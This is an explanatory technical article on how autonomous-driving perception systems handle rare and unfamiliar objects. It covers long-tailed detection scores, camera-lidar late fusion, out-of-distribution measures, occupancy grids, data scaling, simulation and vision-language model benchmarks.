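The nuScenes dataset contains 27,701 labelled cars but only 26 police vehicles, 18 wheelchairs and two ambulances. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Few-Shot 3D Object Detection of LiDAR Point Cloud for Autonomous Driving*, counted each object once, however many frames it appears in. They estimate that recording as many police vehicles as cars would take about 15,000 hours of driving instead of 15.

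A cargo bicycle shares its label with hundreds of ordinary bicycles, but a wheelchair in nuScenes shares its label with only 17 others, which gives a detector little to learn from. A mattress that has fallen off a truck may fit no label, in which case the detector has nothing to learn from.

### Scores for rare classes

The usual nuScenes score merges children, police officers and construction workers into one pedestrian class and ignores strollers and debris. *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* trained and scored detectors on 18 separate classes. Some of the same researchers extended that work in *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (Ma, Peri and colleagues, 2023), which compares their method with detectors from 2025 and 2026.

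The table combines their AP scores with the object counts from Liu and colleagues. CenterPoint uses only lidar, while late fusion combines its boxes with those of a camera detector.

| Class | Objects in training set | Objects in validation set | CenterPoint | Late fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 23,158 | 4,543 | 88.1 | 88.5 |
| Adult | 8,870 | 1,820 | 86.3 | 89.2 |
| Bicycle | 574 | 161 | 48.5 | 77.3 |
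| Construction worker | 457 | 85 | 22.2 | 63.9 |
| Debris | 124 | 40 | 4.3 | 11.4 |
| Child | 122 | 19 | 0.1 | 32.1 |
| Stroller | 55 | 8 | 4.3 | 45.4 |
| Police officer | 31 | 3 | 1.8 | 16.1 |
| Emergency vehicle | 25 | 3 | 10.3 | 28.0 |
| Personal mobility | 20 | 4 | 0.1 | 42.3 |
| Wheelchair | 18 | 0 | No score | No score |

"Personal mobility" covers people on scooters, skateboards and similar devices.

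Newer detectors do little better on rare classes unless their designers target those classes. CenterPoint, from 2021, has an mAP of 76.4 on the most common classes and 3.5 on the six rarest classes that have a score. The corresponding figures are 79.2 and 3.3 for FSHNet, a 2025 lidar detector, and 79.8 and 9.2 for CCF, a 2026 detector that combines cameras and lidar.

The number of training examples is only part of the explanation. The training set has more than twice as many examples of debris as of strollers, yet debris has the lowest late-fusion score. Liu and colleagues left debris out of their own experiments because the label covers rubbish bags, temporary road signs and tree branches, which have no common shape.

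The scores are also uncertain because some come from very few distinct objects. The stroller score comes from eight strollers and the police officer score from three officers, each recorded in many similar frames. With late fusion, AP for children falls from 37.0 within 30 m to 1.5 beyond 30 m, and AP for personal mobility falls from 48.9 to zero. AP for strollers hardly changes, from 42.0 to 40.5. Distance presumably affects stroller detection too, so this exception may only reflect where those eight strollers were.

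Some rare objects in this data are also often occluded. According to Liu and colleagues, more than half of the strollers in the validation set are less than 40% visible. When they built a test of rare classes, they moved more visible examples into it from the training set. This makes the test a fairer measure of learning from few examples, but also easier than real driving.

Argoverse 2, another driving dataset, has 26 classes and more examples of rare classes than nuScenes. On the rarest Argoverse 2 classes, CenterPoint reaches an mAP of 30.2, nearly nine times its score on nuScenes, and late fusion reaches 45.3.

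### What a class hierarchy adds

Many detectors have separate output layers for groups of classes with similar shapes. CenterPoint, for example, groups pedestrians with traffic cones because both are tall and thin. This grouping does not work when one group has to include objects with shapes as different as debris, strollers, scooters and ambulances. Non-maximum suppression within a group can also delete a child's box that overlaps an adult's, because rare classes tend to get lower confidence scores.

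*Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* replaced the groups with one set of layers for all classes and removed duplicate detections only within each class. In Ma and colleagues' tests, this raised mAP over all 18 classes from 31.2 to 39.2. Stroller AP rose from 0.1 to 4.3, but child AP stayed at 0.1.

The researchers then gave each object three labels. A child, for instance, is labelled "child", "pedestrian" and "object". The detector makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each label, so choosing "pedestrian" does not rule out "child". The broader labels also apply to thousands of adults, so the detector can learn features from them that help it recognise children. At test time the software discards the broader labels and keeps only the specific one.

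This raised overall mAP by 1.2 points and the mAP of the six rarest classes by 0.8 points. Sharing features evidently does not make up for having only a few dozen examples.

The same hierarchy supports a more lenient score. When the evaluator computes AP for children, it ignores "child" boxes that fall on adults instead of counting them as false positives. The score is lenient because a car that takes a child for an adult is safer than one that detects nobody, but a child whom the detector labels only as an adult still counts as missed. With late fusion, child AP rises from 32.1 to 44.7 under this rule, which shows that many of the false "child" boxes were on other people. The increase doesn't show how many children the detector found but labelled as something else.

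Average recall that ignores the specific class gives a better idea of how many objects a detector misses. CenterPoint's is 95.5% for people and 89.3% for all labelled objects. Most of the people are adults, so recall for children may be lower, but a detector that misses few people and scores 0.1 on children is probably labelling many children as adults. The wrong label matters mainly because a prediction module may predict different movement for a child than for an adult.

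### Late fusion of camera and lidar

Even people struggle to recognise a stroller in a lidar point cloud. It is usually obvious in a camera image, but its distance is uncertain. Late fusion runs a separate detector on each sensor's data and combines the resulting bounding boxes.

The version in *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* was a simple filter. It kept a lidar box only if a camera detector had reported something nearby. This raised stroller AP from 8.7 to 31.6 and child AP from 0.1 to 5.3, mostly by removing confident false detections. Ma and colleagues' newer version can also correct labels:

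1. CenterPoint returns 3D boxes, and the camera detector Co-DINO returns flat boxes in the image.
2. The software projects each 3D box onto the image and pairs it with a camera box if their IoU is high enough.
3. If the two detectors disagree about the class, the software keeps the position from the lidar and the class and confidence from the camera.
4. If they agree, it combines their confidences.
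5. It multiplies the confidence of an unpaired lidar box by 0.4 and drops an unpaired camera box.

For step 4, the confidence for class c is proportional to

p(c | camera) × p(c | lidar) / p(c),

where p(c) is a constant that the researchers tune for each class. Suppose both detectors give a box a 60% chance of being a stroller, and p(c) is 0.5. The value for "stroller" is 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 0.72, and the value for "not a stroller" is 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.32. The combined confidence is 0.72 / 1.04, or 69%.

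The formula assumes that, for a given class, the two sensors' evidence is independent. When a parked van hides the same half of a stroller from both sensors, their errors are likely to be correlated, and the combined confidence may be too high. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption need not hold exactly.

Their step-by-step results show where the gain comes from:

| Version | mAP, all 18 classes | mAP, six rarest |
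|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 39.2 | 3.5 |
| With class hierarchy | 40.4 | 4.3 |
| With camera detector | 48.1 | 16.9 |
| With more camera training images | 52.6 | 23.5 |
| With confidences put on a common scale | 54.9 | 27.1 |
| With the formula in step 4 | 57.0 | 29.2 |

The camera detector and its extra training images account for most of the improvement. 2D boxes are much cheaper to label than 3D ones, so a camera detector can learn from many more examples. The changes in the last two rows add 5.7 points for the rarest classes, but they involve settings tuned on validation data. If the scores were computed on the same recordings, the gain is probably somewhat overstated, especially for a class with three objects.

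When the researchers replaced the camera detector's output with the correct 2D boxes, mAP for the six rarest classes rose to 73.6. Only the lidar supplies 3D positions in this method, so CenterPoint must already have placed usable boxes around most of the rare objects and mainly failed to label them correctly.

Late fusion does not help the detector find hidden objects. For objects less than 40% visible, average recall was 84.1% with CenterPoint alone and 83.2% with late fusion. In two of the failures Ma and colleagues show, the camera detector found heavily occluded cars that the lidar detector had missed, but the software then discarded the camera's boxes.

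In *FOMO-3D*, Yang, Tu and colleagues (2026) object to this design because it assumes that lidar rarely misses anything, which is untrue for small or distant objects. Their system, from the self-driving truck company Waabi, turns camera detections into separate 3D boxes. It takes a detection from one large pretrained image model, estimates the object's distance with another, and searches along the line of sight for lidar and image features to correct the estimate. The system can therefore keep a camera detection even if the lidar detector found nothing there.

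In Ma and colleagues' comparison, FOMO-3D has an mAP of 27.6 on the six rarest classes, and late fusion has 29.2. The test has too few objects for such a small difference to settle the argument. The occluded cars are more direct evidence for Yang and colleagues' objection than the averages are against it.

Neither result shows that the methods are ready for use in a car. Late fusion takes 360 milliseconds per frame on a professional graphics card, even when the two detectors run in parallel, and a car at 50 km/h travels 5 m in that time.

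### Wheelchairs and other mobility aids

Wheelchairs have no score in the table because all 18 examples are in the training set. They are also not among the 18 classes, and the standard nuScenes score leaves them out, so failing to detect wheelchair users does not lower a detector's score on this dataset.

In their review of camera-based detection, Zhang and colleagues describe the detection of mobility aid users as underexplored and attribute this to a shortage of labelled data. They say detection is difficult partly because a wheelchair user appears low in the image and a detector may misclassify the chair as a small vehicle or a fixed obstacle. They add that people with canes and people with walkers can have similar outlines, particularly from a camera mounted above the street. They mention one system that combines images with depth measurements to recognise canes, walkers and wheelchairs,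 but most of the work they review concerns pedestrians and cyclists.

Aperception system must also judge how far away the person is. Estimating distance from an assumed height works as badly for wheelchair users as for children. If a camera system assumes a height of 1.75 m and a wheelchair user's seated height is 1.3 m, it will estimate that a person 20 m away is about 27 m away.

Some image models can look for wheelchair users using a written description instead of labelled examples. Finding them reliably would not show that the car can also detect an object that nobody thought to describe.

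### Why a new object can get a confident label

A detector's confidence compares the labels it knows. It does not measure how familiar the object is. Many classifiers compute it with the softmax function,

pₖ = e^(zₖ) / Σ e^(zⱼ),

where zₖ is the network's raw score for class k. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the function has to divide all of its confidence among the available classes.

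Suppose a detector gives a bicycle rack raw scores of 4 for pedestrian, 2 for background, 1 for cyclist and 0 for car. The softmax confidence for pedestrian is 83%. Now suppose a second object produces the same pattern of features, but twice as strong. If the last layer only adds up weighted features, all four raw scores double and the confidence rises to 98%, even though the second object may be further than the first from anything in the training data.

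Huang, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) report in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* that PointPillars labelled a bicycle rack as a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.86 and a roadside signboard as a pedestrian with 0.74. In sparse lidar data, both appear as upright shapes of roughly a pedestrian's size. A confidence threshold high enough to remove the rack would also remove many real pedestrians.

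The background class doesn't solve the problem, because its examples of what the detector should ignore, such as bushes and buildings, come only from the training recordings.

### Measuring unfamiliarity

A second score can estimate whether a detection resembles the training data. Huang and colleagues tested several such scores on PointPillars:

- Maximum softmax is the detector's highest class probability, with a low value taken as a sign of an unfamiliar object.
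- Predictive entropy comes from running the network several times with random parts switched off. It is high when the averaged probabilities are spread over several classes.
- Mutual information uses the same runs but measures how much they disagree with one another.
- Mahalanobis distance measures how far the object's features lie from the average for the nearest class, allowing for how much that class normally varies.
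- A normalizing flow gives a density, as in Jiang and colleagues' search for rare vehicles, with a low value taken as a sign of an unfamiliar object.

For features x, and a class with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the Mahalanobis distance is

d = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

A 2 m difference in length therefore matters much less in a class whose members vary by several metres than in one whose members are nearly identical.

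The researchers inserted the lidar points of four kinds of unfamiliar object into KITTI scenes: objects from the CARLA simulator, objects that KITTI leaves unscored, unusual vehicles from the Waymo data (such as diggers and scooters), and background items that PointPillars had mistaken for pedestrians (such as potted plants and bicycle racks). The table shows AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random familiar object as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one, which is 50% for guessing.

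| Score | All | Simulated objects | Unscored KITTI objects | False pedestrians | Unusual vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 90.0 | 96.0 | 95.6 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| Predictive entropy | 83.5 | 85.3 | 78.7 | 86.9 | 80.6 |
| Mutual information | 60.5 | 45.0 | 52.1 | 70.6 | 67.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 83.8 | 88.3 | 86.3 | 72.5 | 88.3 |
| Normalizing flow | 90.3 | 93.6 | 85.8 | 91.7 | 85.4 |

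Softmax confidence does well overall, despite its flaw, because many of the inserted objects received low confidence. It does worse on the false pedestrians, where the normalizing flow leads by nine points, but the flow does ten points worse than softmax on the unscored KITTI objects. No score was best in every case, and Huang and colleagues suggest combining several.

The test has some artificial features. Huang and colleagues adjusted the strength of the inserted lidar returns to match KITTI's, but *Detecting What Matters* argues that differences around an object can still reveal that it was inserted. A real object also blocks the pulses behind it, leaving a shadow in the point cloud that an inserted object lacks.

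More importantly, the researchers inserted only objects that the detector gave a confidence of at least 0.3. A score of this kind applies only to a box the detector has returned, so if the detector misses a person in an unusual costume, there is no box to flag. Huang and colleagues explicitly exclude such cases from their study.

The test also used equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar objects, which makes the scores look more useful than they would be on the road. Suppose ten of a car's 10,000 detections are unfamiliar objects, and a score flags 90% of the unfamiliar objects and 10% of the familiar ones. It will flag nine unfamiliar objects and 999 familiar ones. Fewer than 1% of its warnings will be correct, and a planner could not brake for all of them.

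Another option is to train a network specifically to recognise outliers. *Detecting What Matters* describes a lidar method that creates outliers by stretching or shrinking ordinary objects to unusual sizes, then trains a small network to separate them from normal objects using the detector's features. This gives the network examples of what to flag, but it may mainly learn to flag strange sizes. It could then miss an unfamiliar object with the dimensions of a pedestrian, or wrongly flag a very long truck.

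Camera systems often apply the same idea to individual pixels. A segmentation network assigns each pixel a class such as road, car or building, and a second score marks pixels that fit none of them. Public benchmarks such as SegmentMeIfYouCan test this on photographs of unusual objects on or near roads. Metrics computed over pixels give more weight to large, close objects. If an image contains a cow covering 20,000 pixels and a distant tyre covering 200, a method that finds the whole cow but misses the tyre finds 99% of the anomalous pixels but only half of the obstacles. SegmentMeIfYouCan therefore also measures how well methods detect whole objects.

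### Labelling danger instead of class

*Detecting What Matters* avoids the question of what an object is. Its detector has only two classes, harmful and harmless. An object counts as harmful if enough of its base lies inside a danger zone in front of the car. The zone turns with the steering angle, and its length in metres is

length = 2 × speed + minimum safe distance,

with speed in metres per second. The researchers used this rule to label scenes from the CARLA simulator, then trained a version of BEVFusion on them. The detector receives one front camera image, the lidar points in the same field of view, the speed and the steering angle. It has to learn the zone from the labels. The researchers report that it also detects objects of types absent from its training data and judges whether they are harmful.

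Grouping rare objects into a single obstacle class makes better use of limited labels, because examples of dogs and fallen boxes can both help train the model to recognise obstacles in the lane. However, the model still has to detect the object, and it learned to do so from a known set of objects.

The danger zone is also too simple for a real car, as the researchers partly concede by calling it a proof of concept. Its length grows in proportion to speed, but braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 90 km/h, the zone is 50 m long plus the minimum distance, while a car that brakes at 6 m/s² after a half-second delay needs about 65 m to stop. Under this rule, a child running towards the road from the side also counts as harmless until she reaches the zone.

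### Occupancy: filled space without a name

Occupancy prediction does not depend on bounding boxes or object labels. The system divides the space around the car into a 3D grid of small cells and uses camera images, lidar points or both to estimate the probability that each cell is filled. It often also assigns a class to each filled cell, with a general class for things that fit no other.

Researchers usually produce training labels by combining lidar points from many frames. A cell that contains points is labelled filled, and a cell that pulses passed through is labelled free. Cells that no pulse reached remain unknown, and training normally ignores them. A camera-only system can learn from these labels even though it has no lidar on the road.

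Moving objects complicate this step because combining frames would smear a moving car into a long shape. The software avoids this by using the car's labelled box to line up its points, but an unlabelled animal has no such box. Occupancy prediction therefore depends less on categories than an ordinary detector does, but its training data may still represent unlabelled moving objects poorly.

The main advantage of an occupancy model is that its output can follow an unusual shape. In the earlier example of planks that stick out 1.5 m behind a car, a detector might return a box that ends at the bumper. With cells 0.4 m wide, an occupancy model could mark about four more cells behind the car without deciding whether planks belong to the class "vehicle". It could also mark the front compartment of a cargo bicycle, which a standard bicycle box leaves out.

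Researchers usually score the grid by IoU, here the number of cells filled in both the prediction and the labels, divided by the number filled in either. This measure can hide the errors that matter. If a scene has 10,000 filled cells and the model misses only a pallet that fills six of them, its IoU is 99.94%. Conversely, if the model predicts a thin wall one cell too far away, the IoU for the wall is zero, although the car would still stop. Averaging over classes gives rare classes more weight, but the general class mixes pallets with every other object that has no class of its own.

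Cell size limits how well the grid can represent small objects. A piece of tyre 15 cm high shares a 0.4 m cell with the road surface, so a filled cell there may contain debris or only road. Halving the cell size in each dimension would help, but it would multiply the number of cells by eight, from 640,000 to about 5.1 million for a region 80 m square and 6.4 m high.

No grid can make up for sparse measurements. Take the lidar from the loaded-bicycle example, whose rays land about 17 cm apart horizontally and 35 cm apart vertically at 50 m:

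- At that distance, each row of rays has roughly a 29% chance of hitting a pole 5 cm wide.
- An object 15 cm high can lie entirely between two rows.
- At 100 m, a box 50 cm wide and 50 cm high receives about one ray, which is hard to distinguish from noise.

Combining several frames adds rays as the car moves, but distant objects remain the hardest to measure and leave the most time to react.

Overhanging objects test whether the system uses height correctly. A raised loading ramp 1.2 m above the road leaves the cells beneath it free. A planner that checks only the cells near the ground would drive into the ramp. A planner that flattens the whole grid into an overhead map would avoid the ramp but might also stop for a bridge. The planner has to check the cells the car's body will pass through.

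A simpler lidar method needs no training for object recognition. Software estimates the road surface, removes the points on it, groups the remaining points into clusters, and treats each cluster as a possible obstacle. This can find a mattress as easily as a car, but it may remove a low object along with the road, merge two people who stand close together, or report a cloud of exhaust as an obstacle.

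Training with the class hierarchy also teaches CenterPoint to detect a generic "object", as well as specific classes such as strollers. Ma and colleagues discard this class-agnostic output at test time. Keeping it might help when an object's specific label is uncertain. But its training examples all came from labelled classes, so it may not detect an object outside them, such as a mattress.

A planner needs more information than which space is filled. *Detecting What Matters* gives the example of a heavy metal object that a detector mistakes for rubbish. A filled cell could contain either, and braking hard for an empty plastic bag is also a mistake. A label such as "other", which Uber's 2018 test car used, likewise doesn't indicate how the object will move.

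### The cost of caution

Any of these methods will find more obstacles if engineers lower the threshold at which the car responds, but the car will also brake more often for things that aren't there or don't matter. Huang and colleagues warn that mistaking a bicycle rack for a pedestrian can make a car brake hard or swerve, which endangers the people around it.

If p is the probability that the obstacle is real, and if braking would prevent the collision, braking has the lower expected cost when

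p > F / (F + M),

where F is the cost of braking needlessly and M is the cost of hitting a real obstacle. If a collision is 99 times as costly as needless braking, the car should brake at any probability above 1%. This requires confidence scores that are accurate as probabilities, and the bicycle rack's 0.86 shows how wrong they can be for unfamiliar objects.

The right threshold also depends on how many false alarms each extra detection costs. Suppose a fleet meets 100 real obstacles in a million kilometres, with the following invented results:

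| Threshold | Real obstacles found | Needless braking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 80 | 50 times |
| 0.5 | 90 | 500 times |
| 0.3 | 96 | 5,000 times |
| 0.1 | 99 | 50,000 times |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 lets the model detect six more obstacles but causes 4,500 more needless brakings. Lowering it again to 0.1 lets the model detect three more but causes another 45,000. If one needless braking in 10,000 leads to a rear-end collision, the first change causes about 0.45 extra collisions and the second about 4.5. Assuming each missed obstacle would also have led to one collision of similar severity, the first change makes the fleet safer and the second makes it more dangerous.

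Better evidence can improve both columns at once, but changing the threshold cannot. Late fusion improves both for many rare classes, because the camera removes false strollers and confirms real ones. However, late fusion can do harm when an object has no category. If the lidar detector reports a mattress as a vehicle with a confidence of 0.70 and the camera detector recognises nothing, late fusion reduces the confidence to 0.28. A car with a threshold of 0.3 would then ignore an obstacle that its lidar had found.

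The car also has options between braking hard and carrying on. If an object 80 m ahead is doubtful, the car can ease off the accelerator and collect more measurements as it approaches, with little disruption to traffic behind. At 15 m there may be no time for that, and the threshold determines whether the car brakes.

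## Whether more data, simulation and larger pretrained models close the gap

A company can try to improve its detector's handling of rare objects by recording more traffic, simulating what it has not recorded, or starting from a model pretrained on internet images. How much it gains from recording more traffic depends on how rare the objects are, and can be partly calculated.

### The arithmetic of the tail

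Suppose cars meet a certain shape, such as a bicycle towing a canoe, on average once per million miles. If the meetings are independent, the chance of at least one in n million miles is

P = 1 − e^(−n).

If an unusual object appears at random about once per million miles, the chance of seeing it at least once in n million miles is 1 − e^(−n). This chance reaches 95% when n is ln 20, or about 3, so a fleet needs to drive about three million miles to be fairly sure of seeing the object once. A single sighting does little to improve a detector, and collecting 100 would take about 100 million miles.

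The largest fleets now drive far enough to meet some rare shapes many times. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* reports that Waymo has driven nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles. At one canoe per million miles, its cars should have met about 200. A shape that turns up once per 100 million miles would have an expected count of about two, with a 14% chance that the cars never met it.

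There are many such shapes, and nobody has a list of them. The Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next object belongs to a kind absent from the data so far:

P(new kind) ≈ N₁ / N,

where N is the number of objects observed and N₁ is the number of kinds observed exactly once. To see why this works, take one object out of the data at random. Its kind is missing from the rest only if it was the sole example, and the chance of picking such an object is N₁/N.

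If a million recorded objects include 400 kinds that appear only once, the chance that the next object belongs to a new kind is 0.04%. A car that passes 1,000 objects an hour would meet a new kind about every 2.5 hours.

More data lowers the rate at which the car meets new kinds of object, but slowly if there is a long tail of rare kinds. If the number of kinds in the data grows with the square root of the number of objects, which is one plausible pattern for a long tail, ten times as much data cuts the rate by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The car would then meet a new kind every eight hours. With 100 times as much data, it would meet one every 25 hours, and a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would still meet 400 a day.

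These figures depend on how finely someone sorts objects into kinds, and a detector does not necessarily fail on a new kind. It may draw a good box around a model of cargo bicycle it has never seen. The estimate also assumes that future traffic resembles past traffic, which stops being true when a company moves to a new city.

### How detection improves with more data

In many areas of machine learning, a model's error falls predictably as its training data grow. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the usual form as

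L ∝ βx^c,

where L is the loss on validation data, x is the amount of training data, and β and c are constants that depend on the problem. Because the loss falls, c is negative. Engineers can fit the curve to small datasets and estimate how much more data a target would take. If c were −0.1, for example, halving the loss would take 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as much data.

*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) cautions that these exponents may not be universal. They may arise because natural data have their own power-law structure, which large networks learn to exploit.

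Scaling results for driving depend on the task. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) summarises earlier work that found power-law improvements for forecasting and planning, and roughly log-linear ones for systems that map sensor data directly to driving. Detection seems to improve less regularly. Li and colleagues trained STELLAR on up to 51.2 million examples from 169,000 hours of driving in more than ten US cities. More data always lowered the loss, at every model size, but the curves flattened. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because machine-made labels are of limited quality and driving data is repetitive.

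Their test of the training stages supports the first reason. They scored a 96-million-parameter version of STELLAR on the harder level of the Waymo data, using a form of AP that also accounts for each object's heading.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Waymo Open Dataset only | 66.8 |
| After first training on 50 million machine-labelled examples | 71.5 |
| Same, with 600,000 human-labelled segments in between | 75.7 |

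The machine-labelled data added 4.7 points, and a human-labelled set about one eightieth the size added another 4.2. The second gain built on the first, so comparing them may understate the value of the larger set. Still, the results suggest that a company with few examples of rare shapes may gain more from better labelling than from collecting more driving data.

The full STELLAR model beat the best comparable detectors by 6.3 points for cyclists, 1.8 for vehicles and 1.1 for pedestrians. The public Waymo data contain far fewer cyclists than vehicles or pedestrians, so large-scale training may help most where examples were scarce. But STELLAR also differs from its competitors in size and sensors, which could explain some of the gains. All three classes are common, so a detector could gain several points on each without getting better at detecting a bicycle whose frame is hidden behind a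 load.

### Searching a fleet's recordings

A fleet may have recorded the canoe 200 times without anyone knowing where in the recordings it appears. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo searches its recordings for rare events. Software applies rules to the labels that Waymo's own models have already attached to each drive, looking for instance for animals or furniture on the road, cyclists who lose control, and pedestrians crossing where something blocks the view. For some objects, the researchers also search the recordings with Google's Gemini model.

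An automatic search of 6,391,012 miles of driving kept 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept about 30% of those, roughly 2,070 miles or 0.03% of the total. Without the search, reviewers would have had to watch more than 900 times as much driving.

The 30% measures precision. It doesn't show how many rare events the search missed, which matters more for unusual shapes. If Waymo's models label a loaded bicycle as a pile of rubbish, a search rule for cyclists will miss it.

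Searching by text avoids some of this dependence. *VLM-C4L* (2025) maps images and keywords into a shared set of features and keeps the images closest to a keyword. It collected 1,202 images with glare and 2,509 with fog from CODA, a collection of unusual road scenes. Glare and fog change the whole picture, but a strange bicycle 40 pixels wide has much less effect on the image's features. Searching for one is therefore probably less reliable, unless the software compares smaller regions separately.

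Rare example mining needs neither rules nor keywords, and it has already improved the detection of long vehicles in real traffic.

### Simulated rare objects

TTNews, a transport news outlet, quotes a Waymo spokeswoman as saying that traditional simulators are limited by the road data their developers collect. Such a simulator can move a recorded cyclist into another lane, but it can't create a type of cyclist that nobody recorded.

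In February 2026, Waymo presented the Waymo World Model, which is meant to overcome this limit (Waymo, 2026). It adapts Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of videos, to road traffic, and generates both camera images and lidar data. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a driver leaving the road, and a flooded street with floating furniture. NVIDIA similarly says that its own generator, OmniDreams, covers more rare events than replaying recorded drives.

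These are developers' claims about the range of scenes they can generate. A striking video of a floating sofa does not show whether a detector trained on such scenes recognises more real objects. Ordinary videos contain no lidar, so the model has to generate the sofa's laser returns from what it learned when Waymo adapted it to driving. If those returns are wrong, a detector may learn to recognise generated sofas and still miss real ones.

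Some objects are also rare in the generator's own training data. A generator trained on few loaded bicycles may draw the load too small or leave the whole frame visible, and the detector would then train on an easier object than the real one. Testing on generated scenes would not reveal the problem, because they would contain the same error.

A fair test would train one detector with the simulated objects and another without them, then run both on real recordings of rare objects. 3D-VField comes close to such a test. Training on its deformed cars modestly improved a detector's AP on real American cars, but most of those cars were ordinary.

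Simulation can still be useful without improving the detector. Waymo says its software drives billions of virtual miles before it meets unusual situations on public roads. A planner can learn in simulation how to respond to a floating sofa, but this helps on a real road only if the detector finds the sofa.

### Why captions could help with unseen shapes

An image-text model learns from pictures paired with captions. One network turns each picture into a list of numbers, u, and another turns each caption into a list of the same length, v. Training makes the two lists similar when the picture and caption belong together and different when they don't. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between them,

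similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

*Towards Open World Detection* (2025), a survey, describes this shared space as the link that helps models handle objects outside a fixed list. An open-vocabulary detector uses the space by computing u for each region of an image and comparing it with v for each phrase an engineer supplies, such as "bicycle carrying boxes". The engineer can then add a category by supplying a new phrase, without new bounding-box labels.

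Captions are also much more detailed than traffic labels. An annotator would label a man cycling with a mattress on his back "cyclist", but a caption would probably mention the mattress too, so the model could connect the picture with both cyclists and mattresses. People also tend to photograph what strikes them as odd, so overloaded bicycles may well be more common online than in a random hour of traffic.

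The loaded bicycle also shows how this can go wrong. Suppose its image region has a similarity score of 0.27 with "bicycle" and 0.29 with "pile of boxes". The detector would choose "pile of boxes". That label isn't false, but it would lead the planner to expect a stationary object when the bicycle is moving at 15 km/h. If nobody had supplied either phrase, the detector might return nothing.

Extra images improved Ma and colleagues' scores for the rarest nuScenes classes, which is good evidence that such images help with rare objects. Their camera detector worked from a fixed list of classes, so the result supports the value of more images rather than of captions themselves.

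### Vision-language models on unusual road scenes

A vision-language model accepts images and text and answers in text. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models on Self-driving Corner Cases*, built a test for these models called CODA-LM, which has 9,768 scenes from CODA with both unfamiliar categories and unfamiliar examples of common ones. In one task, the model describes everything in the scene that matters for driving. In another, it describes an object marked with a red rectangle and explains why the object matters. GPT-4 scores each answer by comparing it with a reference text, and people check its scores. The table shows the scores out of 100 on the 500 test scenes. Vulnerable road users are people such as pedestrians and cyclists.

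| Model | Whole scene | Marked objects | Marked vulnerable road users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 25.2 | 51.4 | 42.8 |
| MiniCPM-V 2.5 | 41.1 | 57.2 | 54.8 |
| GPT-4V | 57.5 | 56.3 | 40.6 |
| CODA-VLM | 55.0 | 77.7 | 73.8 |

GPT-4V's score of 40.6 covers its explanations as well as recognition, so it does not mean that the model recognised 41% of the people. CODA-VLM, which the researchers made by further training a small general model on CODA-LM for three hours, scores 33 points higher than GPT-4V on vulnerable road users. Some of that lead probably comes from learning what the reference answers look like, since the same process produced its training answers.

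All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and their successors are much stronger. The more lasting problem is that the rectangle shows the model where to look, which is help a car doesn't get. *ECCV 2024 W-CODA* (2025) describes a competition task that used the same data and also supplied the rectangle. While preparing the dataset, Chen and colleagues found that when they asked GPT-4V to describe a scene, its descriptions concentrated on prominent objects and left out small obstacles. They had to make it go through the scene one category at a time.

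The dataset that Waymo built from its search results tests planning, a later stage than perception. For each of its 4,021 short camera recordings of rare situations, a model has to plan a path for the next five seconds. Human raters scored three possible paths for each scene from 0 to 10. If the model's path stays close enough to one of them, it receives that path's score. At 40 km/h or more, it must be within 1 m to the side and 4 m along the road after three seconds. Outside those limits, the score falls quickly, to a minimum of 4.

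Xu and colleagues started with a simple model based on Gemini that scored 7.14 on a similar internal test. Training it on the rare scenes raised the score to 7.22, using all the cameras raised it to 7.30, and sampling several answers raised it to 7.39. These gains are small on a scale that effectively runs from 4 to 10. The best outside entry they describe, a vision-language model called Poutine, scored 7.99 on the public test.

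The researchers say that extra data from other datasets clearly helped the vision-language entries, but their figures don't clearly show this. HMVLM, which trained only on the rare scenes, scored 7.74, while AutoVLA, which also used nuScenes and another large dataset, scored 7.56. The two also differ in their training methods, so the comparison is little evidence for or against a benefit from extra data.

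A good score here is only indirect evidence of detection. A car can get full marks if it slows down for a mattress it has mistaken for a dog, or if it never detected a half-hidden child but was already driving slowly. *HERMES* (2026) adds annotations to the same recordings and also emphasises their occlusions and vulnerable road users, but the official labels are still ratings of paths rather than boxes.

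### From everyday photographs to traffic

A direct test of pretraining is to take a detector trained on general photographs and run it on traffic scenes. In *Enhancing Vision-Based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Reda, El Sheimy and Moussa (2026) took camera detectors from two families, RT-DETR and YOLO11, all trained on COCO, and tested them on KITTI without further training. They then fine-tuned two of the detectors on KITTI. The scores are mAP, again averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

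| Detector | COCO | KITTI, no further training | KITTI, 10 passes through its data | KITTI, 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-L | 53.0 | 34.3 | 61.7 | 79.1 |
| RT-DETR-XL | 54.8 | 34.5 | Not trained | Not trained |
| YOLO11-L | 55.0 | 51.3 | 64.9 | 76.2 |
| YOLO11-Nano | 40.9 | 44.0 | Not trained | Not trained |

The larger RT-DETR performed barely better than the smaller one on KITTI. YOLO11-L lost only 3.7 points in the move to KITTI, and the smallest model improved. Reda and colleagues attribute the difference between the families to their architecture. YOLO11 relies on local patterns such as edges and textures, while RT-DETR also relates distant parts of the image to each other, and those relations may differ more between photographs and traffic scenes than local patterns do.

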